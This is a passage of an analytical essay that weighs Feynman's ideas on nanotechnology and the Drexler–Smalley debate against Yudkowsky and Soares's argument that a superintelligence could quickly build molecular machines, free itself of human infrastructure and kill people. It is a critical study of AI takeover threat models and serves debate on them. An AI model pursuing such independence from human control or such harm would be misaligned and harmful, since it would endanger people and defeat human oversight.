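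The essay gives three reasons why nanotechnology survived the collapse of its public image. Researchers could do useful work that had nothing to do with tiny robots. Companies could drop the word "nano" and sell vaccines or televisions. The funding also did not depend on quick returns, and federal spending since 2001 came to a little over $45 billion at the highest estimate, spread over many projects. AI looks more exposed on all three counts. Its name is a promise of a thinking machine, ChatGPT is both the famous demonstration and the product, and its funding is mostly private and at least ten times as large. According to the essay, prices would fall violently if investors stopped believing in human-level AI.

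That is a reasonable warning about finance, but the comparison is weaker as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. In 2000 nobody could buy an assembler or anything made by one. AI companies already sell systems that do the sort of work the name suggested, and the essay mentions proving theorems and testing hypotheses. It objects that language models pass such tests by "statistical pattern completion" rather than understanding. Even if that were right, how a machine arrived at a proof would not affect whether the proof is correct.

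Other writers focus on the hype. Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* uses the unkept promises of nanotechnology to warn readers against being fooled again by Silicon Valley. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* describes "nano" as a marketing word that came after "dot-com" and before "AI". Both give good reasons to distrust a label, but little help in judging a particular AI system, which people can now test directly.

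The lesson does hold for more detailed forecasts about AI. Feynman was right that computers would recognise faces, but he did not mention the learning that made it possible. Someone who correctly expects AI to transform medicine or manufacturing could be just as wrong about how it will do so.

### Neglect or difficulty

In the Foresight Institute's *Is it Worth Starting Now?*, J. Storrs Hall blames the delay on neglect. He argues that if people had seriously tried Feynman's shrinking machine shop in 1959, they would have had real molecular machinery by the lecture's fiftieth anniversary. Ten fourfold reductions would shrink a metre-sized system to a micrometre, with parts 10 nanometres wide, and at a leisurely five years each they would take fifty years. He guessed that molecular machinery was still 20 years away if researchers only built upwards from molecules, and perhaps 10 if they also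 pursued Feynman's route.

The arithmetic is fine, but the whole argument depends on the assumption that each step takes five years. Nobody has taken the machine shop through even a few of those steps, and the last ones would need working parts about 40 atoms wide. By 1983, Feynman had come to doubt the method.

Jones rejects a related explanation, that a conservative scientific establishment blocked molecular nanotechnology. He points out that science is decentralised and that proving Nobel laureates wrong is good for a career. He adds that researchers elsewhere could ignore arguments among Americans, and that if the technology were easy to develop, someone in China would probably have done it by now. He thinks the early enthusiasts underestimated the practical difficulties and may have taken the wrong lessons from biology. In 2005 he set out six practical obstacles, and twenty years later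 he saw little progress on them. Roukes had made a similar point in Scientific American in 2001, writing that the trouble "reflects a basic challenge of physics".

Neglect can't explain why another of Feynman's ideas was slow to become useful. In 1981 he proposed a computer that would use quantum mechanics to simulate quantum systems. Physicists and computer scientists took this up within a few years. By the end of 1996 they had a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers and a proof that large machines could work in principle if errors were rare enough. Yet Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, still described the machines as "not very useful yet".

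So neglect explains a good part of the wait for the miniature page, and some of the wait before the STM. It explains much less of what has happened since 1990. Since then, atom-by-atom manufacture has had a famous demonstration, a popular book and a government programme whose founders had quoted Feynman. Works in Progress shares Drexler's complaint that the programme redefined its subject, but Jones's point about the rest of the world still holds.

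The gaps of 26 and 30 years are therefore poor base rates for AI, because they include long stretches when almost nobody was trying, whereas AI now has some of the largest research budgets in the world. Someone who expects AI to stall has to name an obstacle that this effort will not overcome. But effort doesn't guarantee success either. AI was an active field between 1956 and 1973, the period Muehlhauser identifies as the peak of its early hype, and its leading researchers still misjudged the difficulty by decades.

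## The argument from Feynman's physics to superintelligent molecular engineering

Feynman claimed only that the laws of physics, as far as he could see, did not rule out arranging atoms one by one. It takes several more steps to conclude that a superintelligence could do it. Yudkowsky and Soares set out those steps in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Yudkowsky had given a shorter and more confident version in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) The argument has four premises:

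1. Physics permits machines in which every atom sits where the designer wants it.
2. Living cells prove that molecular machines work, and they set only a lower bound on what such machines could do.
3. The remaining obstacle is mostly a lack of understanding, which a superintelligence could overcome by thinking.
4. The experiments it would still need would not take long.

If all four are true, a superintelligence could soon make self-copying machines and use them to build its own factories and power plants. It would then no longer depend on people, and Yudkowsky thinks it could use the same technology to kill them. Feynman's lecture addresses what physics permits and what cells prove is possible, but not how much laboratory work a better mind could skip, which is the part of the argument most open to doubt.

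### What *Nanosystems* added to Feynman

Feynman gave no method for making atoms bond where a physicist put them. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) proposes one, mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting atoms or molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and the chemist looks for conditions that favour the right product. In Drexler's scheme, a tiny arm carries a reactive molecule to a chosen spot and keeps it away from everything else it might react with.

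Heat makes this difficult, because every part jitters at any temperature above absolute zero. For a part on a springy support, physics gives the typical size of the jitter along one direction:

jitter = √(Boltzmann's constant × temperature / stiffness)

At room temperature, with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the jitter is about 0.02 nanometres, or an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A support a hundred times less stiff would jitter by 0.2 nanometres, and the arm would often miss by a whole atom. Drexler therefore designed his machines in diamond and other very stiff materials.

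One gear in this style has about 3,500 atoms, compared with about 10,000 in a molecule of haemoglobin and more than 100,000 in a ribosome. Drexler also deliberately kept his performance estimates low. For example, his computers use sliding diamond rods because rods were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics at that scale. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat his results, such as tiny factories that double in number every hour, as a minimum. But cautious performance estimates don't make the machines easier to build, and none of Drexler's designs can be built until mechanosynthesis works.

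The machines in the AI argument also differ from the ones Drexler came to recommend. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that later studies preferred desktop factories to microscopic machines that copy themselves. *AGI Ruin* describes hypothetical microscopic replicators, made of diamond-like material, that operate in the open, run on sunlight and build themselves from air. Such a replicator would have to collect and purify its own raw materials, while a desktop factory could rely on its owner for them, so evidence that the factory is possible would not be enough to show that the replicator is.

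### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Drexler's earlier book drew the chemist Richard Smalley into nanotechnology, but Smalley became Drexler's best-known critic. Writing in Scientific American in 2001, he answered Feynman's title with "But there's not that much room", as the Foresight Institute quotes him. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, since an atom would often cling to the finger carrying it instead of coming off in the right place.

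*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men argued about Smalley's "fat and sticky fingers" objection. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers. This is a good answer to Smalley's general claim, because if fat and sticky fingers ruled out every kind of molecular assembly, cells could not make proteins.

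Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and asked what it could make. He said that enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that no living thing makes steel or crystals of silicon. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that positioning would replace the solvent. Holding two molecules at the best angle lets them collide repeatedly until they react, and keeping other molecules away prevents most side reactions. For well-chosen reactions, he expected about a million steps a second, each as reliable as a switch in a computer. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked would make "a very, very short list".

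Smalley exaggerated the need for water. The protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not work in ordinary watery surroundings, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review that Congress requested. But one exception is far from a chemistry for building gears, and only experiments could show how long Smalley's list was.

The National Research Council committee reached a similar view. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Engineers could calculate the theoretical speed, error rate and efficiency of the machines he proposed, but could not reliably predict how the machines would perform in practice. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket, which later engineers vindicated, and to studies of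 space elevators, which nobody has built.

The error rate matters so much because the chance of a perfect product shrinks with every atom placed. Suppose a machine builds the 3,500-atom gear one atom at a time and cannot correct mistakes. If it places each atom correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance of a perfect gear is 0.99^3,500, or about one in 2 quadrillion. To get 99 perfect gears out of 100, it can make no more than about three mistakes per million atoms. Cells check for and repair errors, and Drexler planned for backup parts, but both make the system more complicated.

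The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. More than three years later, The New Atlantis reported that the federal government had not funded even these experiments. The best-known critic of the claim that physics permits such machines has not refuted it, but the tests that would show how well the machines could work are still missing.

### What cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-copying factories already exist. Algae can be about a micrometre wide, run on sunlight and double in number in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers should be able to do better than cells, because evolution is a poor designer. It cannot plan ahead, and it rarely finds a design that needs several changes at once if none of them helps alone. It is also slow. By their calculation, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent takes 768 generations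 to spread through a population of 100,000. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but their formula gives 921. The larger figure is correct for an advantage of 1 percent.)

Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, whose folds depend on forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. To show how much room this leaves for improvement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a one-micrometre-wide pressure vessel made of diamond or sapphire. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might well fail.

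The physicist Richard Jones agrees that cells prove that sophisticated molecular machines can exist, but not that Drexler's kind can. At a debate in Nottingham in 2005, he explained that an ordinary machine follows Newton's law, in which force equals mass times acceleration. For a protein in warm water, mass hardly matters, and a different equation applies:

force = friction × velocity + a random force

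The random force comes from water molecules constantly hitting the protein. Drexler tries to suppress this motion with stiff materials, whereas cells use it. In muscle, for example, collisions with water make the protein change shape. Jones put the efficiency of ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, at more than 95 percent. He expected powerful nanotechnology eventually, but thought it would have to copy these methods and that a nanobot would look something like a bacterium.

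J. Storrs Hall replied at the same debate that living things have motors, shafts and propellers at the molecular scale but not at larger ones, which suggests that mechanical engineering suits very small machines. He also showed simulated gears that were more than 90 percent efficient. The biological parts do resemble machine parts in shape, but Jones's objection was about how they work. Jones limited his objection to warm, wet surroundings, so it doesn't show that stiff machines would fail in a vacuum. It does show that biology isn't evidence that they would succeed, because a ribosome proves only that machines that work the way ribosomes do are possible.

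*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) disputes the idea that cells are only a lower bound. Cannell argues that cells copy DNA and move matter around with close to the least energy that physics allows, so no superintelligence could build replicators that use much less. Commenters on his post answered that energy use is only one measure of performance. A bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Cannell's argument counts against the idea that artificial replicators would outdo living ones in every way, which matters if both depend on the same sunlight. But even if he is right about energy, that doesn't limit how strong a machine can be or what it can make.

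*re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that diamond is brittle and that every material involves trade-offs. Strong bonds also make construction harder, since a tool that bonds strongly to its load has trouble letting go.

### The attempt to build with diamond

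In the early 2000s Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to develop diamond mechanosynthesis. They hoped to place atoms with many program-controlled tools at once by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Most members worked on theory.

One of their computer studies tested a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms at its tip. The tool had to press the pair onto a diamond surface and then pull away without it. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but pulling it off again took less energy than leaving it behind, and the germanium tool failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five. A silicon version failed every time. A later paper disputed these results, reporting that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. The first study also found that two loaded tools could fuse if they met, so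 a factory would have to keep them apart.

When two simulations of a single step disagree this much, the step has to be tested in a laboratory. The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work in 2008. It gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, researchers can often repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. The team then had much more success with silicon, where it used mechanical force to operate an atomic-scale switch.

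Other experiments show that chemistry by positioning is possible in simple cases. In 1999, Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee of Cornell University used an STM to bond a carbon monoxide molecule to a chosen iron atom, as David Forrest described at the Nottingham debate. They worked at 13 degrees above absolute zero and used electric current to pick up and release the molecule. The National Research Council describes an Australian project that placed single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. But Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used an STM to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

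Yudkowsky and Soares's general reply to failures like the one with diamond is that engineers need only one design that works. The thousands of flying machines that failed before the aeroplane did not prove that flight was impossible. This is a good argument against giving up on molecular machines because one material is difficult. It is a weaker reason to expect quick success, because every step of a given route has to work. If a route has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of working, the whole route has an 11 percent chance. Ten independent routes of that kind would give a 68 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But real routes are not independent, since many need a tool that lets go cleanly or a microscope that can check the result.

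They also suggest that an AI could start with designed proteins instead of a microscope, much as Drexler proposed in 1981. Proteins already help form non-protein materials, such as bone. This route avoids the problems at Nottingham at first, but a protein arm is soft and would jitter more than a stiff one. The AI would also face the same chemical problems once it started to build with diamond.

### Thinking and experiment

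How quickly a superintelligence could solve these problems depends on whether progress is limited by ideas or by experimental results. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the structures of many proteins on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky is right that those critics underestimated what software could do. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and no comparable set of results exists for mechanosynthesis.

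Simulation can only partly fill the gap. Exact quantum calculations require too much computing for all but the smallest systems. With a common approximation, a structure with ten times as many atoms takes about a thousand times as much computing. Simple versions of this approximation also poorly model the weak attraction between surfaces, which matters a great deal in machines with tiny moving parts. An AI might find better approximations, or use only reactions it can predict with confidence. It would still need some measurements to learn which predictions to trust.

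Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. Suppose molecular machines would take human researchers 30 years, and a tenth of that time would go on laboratory work that nobody can speed up. Thinking 10,000 times faster would cut the total to three years. If laboratory work were 1 percent of the time, the total would be about 111 days, and if it were 0.1 percent, about 12 days. The result depends almost entirely on the share of laboratory work, which nobody knows. The Nottingham team already had a tool design and a plan, but spent its ten months trying to get a clear image. A superintelligence could plan better experiments and run many at once, but it would still have to wait whenever one experiment needed the product of another.

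Recent work in biology suggests that AI can reduce both kinds of delay. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published enzymes, designed from scratch with AI, that carry out a reaction in several steps. This supports the claim that thinking can replace much of the trial and error, although the group still had to make its designs to learn which ones worked. The enzymes also use water to split molecules, so they don't answer Smalley's question about chemistry without water. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described how GPT-5 had planned experiments for a robotic laboratory. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells, and cut the cost by 40 percent. Robots can save time by testing thousands of liquids side by side, but this helps the protein route much more than it helps researchers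 repair a microscope tip.

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently powerful AI would "not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming capabilities independent of human infrastructure, with nanotechnology as his usual example. Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful in the 2025 supplement, where they say that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed, or that the first AIs smarter than people could build such machines. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they see the problem as mostly one of thinking and do not expect testing to take very long. They also say that their book doesn't depend on this guess. Its takeover scenario does not assume that the AI can build things atom by atom, and they believe a superintelligence would defeat humanity even if no such technology were possible.
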